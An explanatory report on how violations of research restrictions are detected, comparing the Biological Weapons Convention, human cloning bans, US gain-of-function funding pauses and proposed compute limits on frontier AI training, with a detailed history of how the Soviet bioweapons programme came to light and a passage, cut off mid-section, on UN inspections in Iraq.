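# Detecting violations of research restrictions: bioweapons, human cloning, gain-of-function research and frontier AI

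## What was restricted, and what it takes to see a violation

Governments sometimes ban or suspend a line of research because they think its products are too dangerous, accidents are too likely, or the work itself is wrong. They have done this for biological weapons since the 1970s, for human cloning since the 1990s, and for certain experiments on dangerous viruses since 2014. Researchers and some officials now propose comparable limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models. All these rules depend on someone noticing violations, which is much more likely for some rules than for others. Arms control specialists call this problem "verification", and most of the theory about it comes from their field, where the parties are rival states.

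### Three restrictions and a proposal

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the only treaty of the three. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, came into force on 26 March 1975 and now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Under Article I, which the overview quotes, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents unless both the kind and the amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of banned germs, so a culture that is lawful for vaccine research can be unlawful if it is kept for use in weapons.

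The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) leaves its members to check compliance themselves. Each member must prohibit the forbidden work on its own territory and consult the others when problems arise, and any member may ask the UN Security Council to investigate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared the BWC with four other security arrangements and found that it has no formal process for inspection or verification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a member can demand an inspection of another member, the inspectors can set out within 12 hours of giving notice, and the accused state may not refuse them.

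Human reproductive cloning is illegal only where national law bans it, because the UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. Reproductive cloning means making an embryo that carries the genes of an existing person and bringing it to birth. Some countries that ban it, including Britain, allow research cloning, which stops at the embryo or its cells. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Police and prosecutors enforce these laws, with any help they get from the bodies that license fertility clinics.

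The United States restricts gain-of-function research by limiting federal funding. This research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed part of it makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. On 17 October 2014, the White House science office and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a moratorium on projects meant to have that effect in mammals with influenza, SARS or MERS viruses, as the Congressional Research Service recorded at the time. The measure, which the U.S. Government (2014) called a "research funding pause", bound federal agencies and the people who wanted their grants. Under *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, the head of an agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public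 health or national security. The notice only encouraged scientists who already had funding to pause. NIH also did the checking, starting with its own portfolio, where it initially identified 18 projects, according to HHS. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) again relies on prohibitions on federal funding.

Proposals to restrict AI usually limit the amount of computation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as its test case an agreement between the United States and China under which neither may carry out a training run above an agreed size, called the compute threshold, unless it declares the run in advance and accepts monitoring. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by using large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters. Engineers measure its size in FLOP,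 or single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, which is about 990 trillion operations a second. Dividing the total work in a training run, measured in FLOP, by the speed of a data centre gives the time the run would take. California's AI safety law SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros). A single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to do that much work. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they averaged 40 per cent of full speed, about 29,000 of them could finish in 100 days.

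The BWC forbids a purpose, a cloning ban forbids an act with a visible result, the American pauses forbid a use of public money, and a compute limit would forbid training above a set amount of computation. An observer must infer a purpose from the equipment, the amounts, the secrecy and the people. Successful cloning produces a child whose genes match somebody else's, which a laboratory can test. An agency's grant files show most of what a funding pause covers, but not privately funded work, which the pause doesn't restrict. Operations can in principle be counted, but the count is a proxy for what people fear, which is what the finished model can do. Daley points out that better training methods can let a run below the threshold produce the outcome the threshold was meant to prevent.

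### Collecting evidence, judging it, and being in time

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a party is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the party is following the rule. Monitors look for signatures, which are observable traces that an activity leaves, such as a building, a purchase, a power load, a publication or a birth.

A Cold War negotiation shows how much monitoring and verification can differ. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to back a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. Both numbers were, in Daley's account, political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. No seismologist had calculated that three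 inspections were too few or that seven were enough. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking.

Discussions of compliance also tend to conflate three questions: whether the party kept the rule, whether anyone could have seen a breach, and whether they would have seen it soon enough to act. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. The Soviet Union broke the BWC with a secret weapons programme, and defectors, rather than the treaty's own procedures, exposed it. By contrast, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq, before the 2003 war, obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, so inspectors could never reassure the world that its programmes had ended for good.

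A clean record is weak evidence of compliance when monitoring would probably have missed a breach. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that the monitoring never raises false alarms. If the monitoring would catch a cheat nine times in ten, finding no violations should reduce that probability to about 2 per cent. If it would catch a cheat one time in ten, the same finding should reduce it only to about 18 per cent.

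Whether detection comes in time depends on when the harm becomes irreversible. A weapons stockpile can sit unused for years, so it can still be destroyed if it is discovered late. An experiment that makes a virus more transmissible creates its main accident risk as soon as it succeeds. With AI, the irreversible step may be copying the finished model. Daley writes that if a regime detects a prohibited run only after that point, the detection comes too late to serve as a warning.

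### Access that reassures one side exposes the other

Enough access would settle most doubts about compliance. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that a government's weapons programmes, unlike its resolve, are not inherently hard to observe, because a state that wants others to believe it can open its territory to them. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot fully explain why arms control is rare. Their explanation is that inspectors who learn enough to rule out cheating also learn other things. For example, a visit that confirms that a base has no forbidden weapons may also show how best to attack it.

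They put this into a model with two states, one of which may arm while the other watches. In each short period the arming state can spend an amount k on a secret attempt, which succeeds with probability λ. Success is plain for all to see; a failed attempt comes to light with probability τ. Without inspections, a deal not to arm holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what the arming state risks. S is the value that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward for good behaviour, which it withdraws if it finds out. The bracket is the chance that it does find out, either because the attempt succeeds or because it fails and monitoring catches it. The right side is the temptation: the gain G from ending up newly armed, compared with ending up caught and punished, times the chance of success, less the cost of trying.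 The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts what happens next period. (The paper writes G out as a difference between two payoffs.)

With the invented values δ = 0.99, λ = 0.1, k = 0.5, S = 20 and G = 40, the deal holds if monitoring catches a failed attempt at least 8 per cent of the time. Doubling the prize G to 80 raises that figure to 31 per cent. How good monitoring has to be thus depends partly on what the cheat stands to win, and a state that expects a decisive advantage from the forbidden technology needs much closer watching.

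Inspections raise τ. In the model, they may also improve the watching state's expected outcome from a conflict and worsen the inspected state's. A deal with inspections must therefore be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the watching state does not attack the state it has been inspecting. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so no deal is possible even though both sides would be better off with one.

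Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of those years covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself.

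Other scholars blame domestic politics more. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off already rules out monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible and helps explain why some have intrusive verification and others very little. Daley expects the trade-off and domestic politics to reinforce each other in the case of AI.

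The trade-off affects some research restrictions more than others. It mostly doesn't apply to cloning bans and funding pauses, because each government imposes them on its own scientists. A government that inspects its own universities or fertility clinics may face complaints about privacy and trade secrets, but it doesn't help a rival attack it. The trade-off does apply to the BWC, and would apply to an AI agreement between the United States and China, because inspections could reveal information useful to a rival.

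### Distinguishability and integration

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers the fullest theory of why. Vaynman and Volpe observe that nearly every military technology has civilian relatives, so calling something "dual use" explains little. They look instead at distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and integration, which is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. For research restrictions in general, it is more useful to define distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell the forbidden use from the permitted ones.

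Four attributes determine how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones. The first is physical properties. A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and material, whereas germs are microscopic and the same species may serve a vaccine maker and a weapons programme. The second is the development pathway, or whether both uses need the same equipment and methods. After the First World War the Allies told their inspectors in Germany to separate general machinery from machinery for making arms, but the inspectors found that many machines did both. One firm, Rheinmetall, built artillery under the guise of railway work. The third is the deployment pattern. In the 1970s Soviet and American civilian rockets stood above ground at well-known launch centres, while military missiles sat in silos at isolated ranges. The fourth is the speed of conversion, because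 others have more time to notice a factory switching to weapons if the switch is slow.

Integration depends on the range of a technology's uses and on its marginal cost, because cheaper technologies spread more widely. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection reveals about things other than the suspected violation. An inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for armed drones may also learn the weak points of other military drones, the country's capacity to build more of them in wartime, and the design of a commercially valuable power system. A nuclear plant is separate from most other state activities, so an inspector there learns little about the country's army.

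States need more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and that monitoring has greater drawbacks for them when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe tested the four combinations of high and low distinguishability and integration on 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with. Some of these technologies changed character over time, so they counted 29 episodes.

| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
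|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Permissive zone: few obstacles. 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets since 1970 | Disclosure constraint: states avoid or restrict inspections. 16 episodes, such as warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Detection constraint: states need intrusive inspections and can often accept them. 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology | Dead zone: states need inspections and cannot accept them. 5 episodes, such as cyber weapons |

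Long-range rockets show that a technology can move from one cell to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles had been moved into silos and the space launchers had become larger and more specialised. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the negotiations that led to the first limits on these missiles.

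Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites had few functions, and an orbiting bomb would have been hard to disguise as a scientific instrument. From the 1970s, the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and satellites had become important to both armies and commerce. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. These weapons fall in the "dead zone", where violations are very hard to detect, inspections would risk exposing highly sensitive information, and solving either problem makes the other worse.

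*Dual Use Deception* rates 23 of its 29 episodes as strongly supporting its theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as counting against it. That fit is almost too good, given that the paper grades both the attributes and the outcomes itself. It has only two episodes in the permissive zone, both about rockets and satellites. It also assumes that other influences are constant, and does not claim that technology alone determines the outcome. The individual histories are more persuasive than the tally, especially the rocket case, where negotiating positions changed along with the technology.

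### Where biotechnology and AI fall

Biotechnology is the episode that matters most here, and the only one with just moderate support. Vaynman and Volpe rate its military and civilian uses as extremely hard to distinguish on all four attributes for the whole period from 1915 to 2020. Weapons research uses the same organisms, equipment and skills as medicine, it can be hidden inside a real pharmaceutical institute, and a defensive programme can turn offensive quickly. They rate integration as low until 1953, when the discovery of the structure of DNA laid the basis for modern biotechnology. After that, integration stays low in the military, where germ weapons remained a speciality of small units, but becomes high in civilian use. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982, and by 2000 there were more than 125.

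The agreements partly fit this history. In 1925, when integration was still low, states signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their production. Battlefield use is about the most visible thing a state can do with such weapons. The BWC of 1972 also banned development and possession, at a time when the theory places biotechnology in the dead zone and predicts almost no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this exception to American beliefs. The United States saw little military value in germ weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe think the negotiators got a treaty because they did not press for the monitoring it needed, and wonder whether no treaty would have been better.

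Chemical weapons are an awkward comparison because they have the same grades as modern biotechnology (hard to distinguish, low military integration, high civilian integration), yet the chemical treaty has the intrusive inspections that the biological one lacks. *Dual Use Deception* also lists the two technologies in different zones. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to industry. Chemical companies were used to heavy regulation and, by the 1990s, had few secrets left that would help a competitor, so governments could persuade them to accept inspections. Biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries and fought inspections hard. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the grades alone could not have predicted which treaty would include inspections. How much companies have to hide when a treaty is negotiated seems to matter at least as much as how widely the technology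 has spread.

*Dual Use Deception* concludes that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose deep in the code. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that no state would let a rival look inside, and the two problems together would put AI squarely in the dead zone.

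This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies. It also concerns limits on military uses of AI, which, like the BWC, would forbid a purpose. A compute threshold applies to the size of a training run whatever its purpose, so an observer would only have to distinguish very large runs from smaller ones and from other computing, not military models from civilian ones. Even so, the authors' appendix is discouraging. It quickly grades technologies left out of the test, and lists semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used. The authors excluded such cases partly because states had never seriously tried to limit them and had little to gain from doing so. Including them would have made the theory look better than it deserved.

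Daley considers large AI computing installations harder to monitor than missile silos but easier than fermenters. They draw power, need cooling and depend on a concentrated chip industry, all of which an outsider can observe to some degree. But the same installation may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a monitor checking the size of one computing run may also learn about this other work.

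For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, because others can see the effects of behaviour. They concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That advice suits weapons better than research, because restrictions on research are usually meant to stop the work before it has observable effects.

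## The Biological Weapons Convention and the hidden Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that sponsored the BWC, and it was already violating the treaty on the day the treaty took effect. This case provides more evidence than any other about how, and how slowly, a large, secret biological programme comes to light.

### What a suspicious member can do

Article I bans germs and toxins held without a peaceful justification, as well as weapons and equipment designed to use them in war (US State Department, 2025). A bomb built to scatter bacteria would therefore prove a breach by itself, but a tank of anthrax culture might have a peaceful justification.

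The article does not mention research. Britain's 1969 draft would have banned research aimed at making weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this ban out of the text they agreed in 1971. The prohibition starts at "develop", a word the treaty does not define, so a state may lawfully study the most dangerous germs for defence.

Article V requires members to consult one another, and members later agreed that any of them could call a formal meeting open to all the others, though such a meeting cannot order anyone to open a laboratory. Cuba called one in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the meeting reached no definite conclusion.

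A complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI should contain all possible evidence, and treaty members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The accuser therefore needs good evidence before the only procedure that could collect it can begin. Five states on the Council hold a veto, including the treaty's three sponsors, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any investigation of itself.

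### Why the negotiators did without inspections

British diplomats, who first proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, accepted that nobody could verify it in the usual sense. Weapons plants use the same equipment as civilian industry and have few distinctive features visible from outside, as Smithson points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. The Soviet Union also opposed on-site inspections, and insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty.

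Western governments also thought they were risking little, because Washington saw little reason for Moscow to cheat. In a 1969 estimate that informed President Nixon's decision, the CIA said the Soviet military doubted the value of weapons with delayed and unpredictable effects. The agency thought the Soviet Union had some ability to retaliate in kind, but that political considerations "would weigh very heavily against Soviet initiation of the use of BW".

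Smithson, who has visited 16 former Soviet weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred of their scientists, thinks the CIA's estimate was very wrong. But according to the same article, Soviet commanders in the late 1960s were losing interest in germ weapons now that they had a large nuclear arsenal. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, revived that interest by arguing that new biotechnology could produce better weapons. The estimate may therefore have been roughly right about Soviet attitudes when the CIA wrote it, but out of date two years later. The treaty had no monitoring, so its members had no way of noticing the change.

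### A weapons programme inside a drug industry

The Soviet leadership ordered the modern programme in a classified 1971 decree, while diplomats were still negotiating the BWC. In 1972, the year the treaty opened for signature, the government set up a secret council under the Academy of Sciences to supervise the work. A 1973 decree created Biopreparat, an industrial association that gave the programme civilian cover. When the treaty came into force in March 1975, a Soviet diplomat declared that the country had no biological weapons and was doing nothing the treaty prohibited.

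The programme came to employ about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, by Smithson's count. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for a Ministry of Defence directorate, and 10,000 on crop and livestock diseases under the Ministry of Agriculture. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, saw germ weapons as a surprise advantage over America at a fraction of the cost of other arms.

Much of the civilian cover was real. Many Biopreparat plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export, so a visitor who asked what a plant produced could have received a truthful answer. The cover also misled the staff. Scientists joined to study how bacteria or viruses cause disease, and managers told those who reached the second of four clearance levels that the work was a defence against an American programme. Scientists learned that it was offensive only at the third level, and few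 people ever knew everything their own institute did.

### What satellites and analysts could not settle

American intelligence had found one of the most important sites before the treaty existed. Captured German files identified Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea, as a place for testing germ weapons, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed buildings and security consistent with a military site. In 1965, however, analysts declined to classify it as a biological test site because the test grids looked small and poorly defined compared with known Soviet and American proving grounds, the airstrip was basic, and people lived on another island three miles away. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still called Vozrozhdeniye a "candidate" in 1986.

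The analysts expected a Soviet proving ground to look like an American one. The Soviet site was less elaborate, so they were cautious and did not classify it as a proving ground. Their caution was reasonable, given how little the photographs showed.

Factories were even harder to assess. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the bunkers could be identified from above, but the other buildings showed no outward sign of the huge production lines inside. Even a correctly identified fermentation plant would have been weak evidence of a weapons programme. Suppose that every state with a weapons programme has such a plant, and that a state without a programme has a 90 per cent chance of having one for its drug industry. An observer who put the chance of a weapons programme at 20 per cent should then raise that estimate to only about 22 per cent after seeing the plant.

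Analysts also read Soviet scientific journals and tracked state spending. Heavy investment in biotechnology from 1974 was consistent with a weapons programme, but equally consistent with a country trying to catch up after decades in which official doctrine had suppressed genetics. By the 1980s American agencies had linked at least seven military facilities to the programme, identified the secret council's role, and agreed that Soviet scientists were trying to engineer pathogens. These conclusions were right, but Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said that the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they too often went beyond the evidence. Other governments had little reason to accept estimates that did not convince the agency's own specialist.

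### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. They had been downwind of Compound 19, a military biological site where staff had failed to replace a ventilation filter. About ten days after the accident, an official began telling local doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

That explanation was plausible, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, there had been earlier outbreaks in the region, and people do catch it from infected animals. The authorities' response was more revealing. According to a DIA assessment of March 1980, which relied on four informants, they moved patients to a vacated military hospital, ordered vaccinations, kept mourners from the funerals, and bulldozed or resurfaced large parts of the military complex. The most useful informant, a physician, had spoken to doctors whose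 patients' symptoms did not fit infection through food or a cut in the skin. Seven or eight reservists who had been inside the complex died of anthrax of the lungs.

The United States asked Moscow for an explanation the same month, while the BWC's members were holding their first review conference in Geneva. Moscow repeated the meat story. Article V provided for no further steps, and the United States made no formal complaint under Article VI. It had second-hand testimony about symptoms, but no access to the patients, the autopsies or the site.

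A US government report to Congress accused the Soviet Union of violating the BWC as early as January 1984, but outsiders had reason to hesitate before believing it. Washington had weakened its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for "yellow rain" attacks in Southeast Asia. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists argued that the yellow spots presented as evidence were bee droppings. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with medical evidence for their government's claim that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and Meselson, among others, found their account plausible.

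Meselson and colleagues investigated in the city in 1992 and 1993, and published *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* in 1994. At least 66 people had died. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used lists of the dead, interviews with families, and tissue samples and notes that two local pathologists had kept. They then mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Deaths from bad meat would have followed the pattern of sales instead, so the evidence for an airborne release was close to decisive.

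Even so, the map proved only that anthrax had leaked into the air from a military laboratory, not that the Soviet Union had breached the BWC. A state may keep anthrax to test vaccines, and laboratories doing lawful work also have accidents. A large release would have been harder to explain as defensive research, but outsiders could not reliably measure how much was released; the DIA's 1986 figure was a hundred times the one Smithson gives.

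### Two defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He could describe the purpose of the work, which no photograph had shown. His account overturned the British and American assumption that a state with nuclear weapons would not develop biological ones.

The two governments kept this from the public and from nearly all the treaty's other members. Their ambassadors raised the matter privately in Moscow in May 1990, when both countries wanted Mikhail Gorbachev to survive politically and needed Soviet agreement on German reunification. Gorbachev had approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan in 1987 to develop new agents and build more production plants.

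After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin conceded in January 1992 that it had violated the treaty, and in April he decreed an end to the work. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused it. In September a deputy foreign minister said the offensive programme had run from 1946 until March 1992. Innocent explanations were much less plausible once the accused government had admitted to the violation.

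Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected to the United States later in 1992. Unlike most of the staff, he had seen the whole programme, including its production capacity and its plans for war. One senior scientist dismissed his account of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy", and his debriefers began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined them. Another Soviet scientist, Serguei Popov, had been in America for eight years before intelligence officials asked to interview him.

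Some scepticism was sensible, because defectors may exaggerate their importance. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that Alibek had overstated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make each year, and another defector's false story about Iraq later helped to justify a war. The Soviet defectors' central claim holds up because visitors saw some of the equipment and Moscow admitted to the programme.

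Surprisingly few insiders came forward for a programme of this size. If its staff averaged only half the eventual 65,000, they worked nearly half a million person-years between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection, the first by anyone senior. The KGB watched staff constantly, only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad, and no newspaper or court would have helped a whistleblower.

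### The trilateral visits

Pasechnik's information led to an exchange of visits between the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain. Smithson writes that the Politburo planned to admit foreigners only to sites it had already cleaned up, and that Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons work should resume afterwards. Staff memorised cover stories and hid whatever they could move.

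The visitors saw seven research and production sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994. They found chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, reinforced buildings, and far more containment than the work their hosts described would need. They also concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting research on plague. A defensive programme can justify a test chamber, since researchers need to know how an attack would spread, but the combination of equipment, scale and false answers was harder to justify. Being on site also let the experts ask follow-up questions, which satellite surveillance does not allow.

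In September 1992 the three governments had put the arrangement into writing. Their statement allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews, and, later, reciprocal visits to military sites. Reciprocity caused trouble because it brought Russian inspectors into Western drug companies, which feared for their trade secrets, and because the governments could not agree on rules for military laboratories. The talks petered out around 1996. In Smithson's view, Washington and London never applied enough political or economic pressure to close the programme.

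As a result, no outsider has inspected the core biological sites of Russia's Ministry of Defence. The visits had confirmed only the civilian half of the programme, and Russian officials were meanwhile retreating from Yeltsin's admissions. Russia's 1992 declaration to the BWC's members played down the Soviet programme, claiming it had achieved nothing of military significance, and Russian diplomats again blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on contaminated meat.

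### How long detection took

The delay depends on when one starts the clock and on whose knowledge counts.

| Starting point | Until Pasechnik told Britain (October 1989) | Until Yeltsin's decree (April 1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty opens for signature, April 1972 | 17½ years | 20 years |
| Treaty comes into force, March 1975 | 14½ years | 17 years |
| Sverdlovsk outbreak, April 1979 | 10½ years | 13 years |

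The fairest single figure for how long detection took is seventeen years, from 1975, when the treaty's obligations took effect, to 1992, when the public first had firm grounds for believing that the Soviet Union had violated them. The US government was already asking about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but for twelve more years it lacked the means to prove its justified suspicion in a way others would accept.

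The delay might easily have been longer, because Pasechnik's defection was one man's decision and the public admission followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. By then the Soviet programme had produced weapons, including antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. According to Smithson, the development of still more advanced agents stopped largely because the Soviet economy failed.

### Current accusations

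In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the US State Department found that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating Articles I and II of the BWC. Article II requires members to destroy their old weapons or divert them to peaceful use. The department expressed "concerns" about China and Iran, which is a weaker finding. It defines a biological warfare programme as an effort approved by a country's leaders and intended to produce agents for use as weapons, so each finding depends on a judgement about intentions.

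The published case against Russia rests on history, secrecy and construction. The department believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. Russia has never listed its military biological sites in the annual declarations that BWC members exchange, and it has made disclosing information about the Soviet programme a crime. It is also renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists turned viruses into weapons. Satellite images show a large expansion there, including a high-containment laboratory, according to *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*, a 2025 *Science* article reprinted by Portside. Russia says it is developing defences against biological weapons. The treaty permits such work, which would require much the same construction.

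This is a strong case that Russia has failed to account for what it inherited, but much weaker proof that it is making weapons today. Andrew Weber, a former American official who helped to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant, told *Science* that the department's 2024 report, which also accused Russia, was "the visible tip of an underwater mountain of intelligence", according to the Portside reprint. He may well be right, but outsiders can't weigh evidence they haven't seen, and American agencies have been both right and wrong about such programmes before.

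The open evidence on North Korea is thinner. The report lists the country's capabilities, such as growing bacteria and editing genes, and notes that it has submitted only one declaration, in 1990, which said it had nothing to report. Many countries have the same capabilities, and North Korea is secretive in general. The unqualified finding that it has a dedicated weapons programme must therefore rest mostly on intelligence that the department has not published.

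The department admits that it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted health and defence research from prohibited work, and that it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open. It still asserts that Iran "has not abandoned its intention" to pursue offensive research. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the same phrase from an edition published six years earlier, so the department's public argument has hardly changed.

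The department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If that is correct, China was in breach of the BWC for several years after joining in 1984. The present concern is military research on toxins from sea creatures, which could be used for medicine, defence or weapons. American defence officials raised it with their Chinese counterparts in 2019. A former official told *Science*, in the article that Portside reprinted, that the Chinese side responded with accusations about American weapons programmes and broke off the talks. This was the kind of consultation that Article V provides for, and it increased suspicion without producing evidence either way.

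Compliance reports are also political documents. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2020 that the first Trump administration was using them to justify leaving arms control treaties. This is another reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, although the criticism was not specifically about biological weapons.

Accidents are still hard to interpret. In October 2026 an employee of a Russian plague research institute died and officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The Soviet Union used some anti-plague institutes to look for potential weapons. But such institutes also protect the public from plague, which occurs naturally in Russia, so a death at one of them is not evidence of a violation.

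After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of funding military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. It first called a formal meeting under Article V, which was held in Geneva that September and ended without agreement. In October it complained to the Security Council under Article VI, the only state ever to do so, and proposed that a commission of the Council's members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, so the proposal failed for lack of votes rather than because of a veto.

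The documents Russia produced showed American support for Ukrainian laboratories, which neither Washington nor Kyiv had denied. Both governments described the work as disease surveillance and the safe storage of pathogens, part of an American effort that began with securing former Soviet weapons sites. UN disarmament officials told the Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had no mandate or capacity to investigate one. No formal investigation has examined Russia's claim, but the public evidence shows no agents or quantities that lack a peaceful justification.

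The dispute resurfaced in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released documents on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries (RFE/RL, *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*). The head of Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical defence troops called the documents further proof of a Ukrainian breach and promised to pursue the matter internationally (Feshchuk, *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*, in the Russian state outlet Vesti). Raymond (2026) rejected the weapons claims in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*. Proof of funding, even for work on dangerous pathogens, does not establish a breach of Article I, which depends on what the laboratories held and why.

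## Inspections in Iraq and the attempts to give the treaty inspectors

Iraq's biological weapons programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one, with about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians by Smithson's estimate. International inspectors did much to expose it, whereas the Soviet programme came to light mainly through defectors. The inspectors needed four years and powers that no treaty provides. During those years, diplomats were also trying to add inspections to the BWC, an effort that failed in 2001 and resumed in 2022.

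### Powers that came from a lost war

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Its Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. The inspectors did not have to negotiate each visit. Iraq also had a strong reason to satisfy them, because the Council kept economic sanctions in place in the meantime, including an embargo on Iraqi oil.

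UNSCOM could enter sites without notice, interview staff, take samples, read records, install cameras and tag equipment. By October 1995, a U-2 spy plane had flown 269 missions for UNSCOM, and its own aerial team had flown more than 600, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). UNSCOM expected its operating costs to reach $100 million by the end of that year, not counting the staff, equipment and services that governments lent it. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention do not have a spy plane or the backing of an oil embargo, as UNSCOM did.

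### Declarations and visits

Iraq first had to declare its past weapons work and list all equipment that could serve either weapons or civilian purposes. UNSCOM then compared the lists with what its teams found. Iraq initially denied having any biological weapons, then claimed that ten people had done basic military research between 1986 and 1990 and had written ten papers. Smithson writes that in the late summer of 1991 the head of the programme made its scientists sign a document accepting execution if they revealed the truth.

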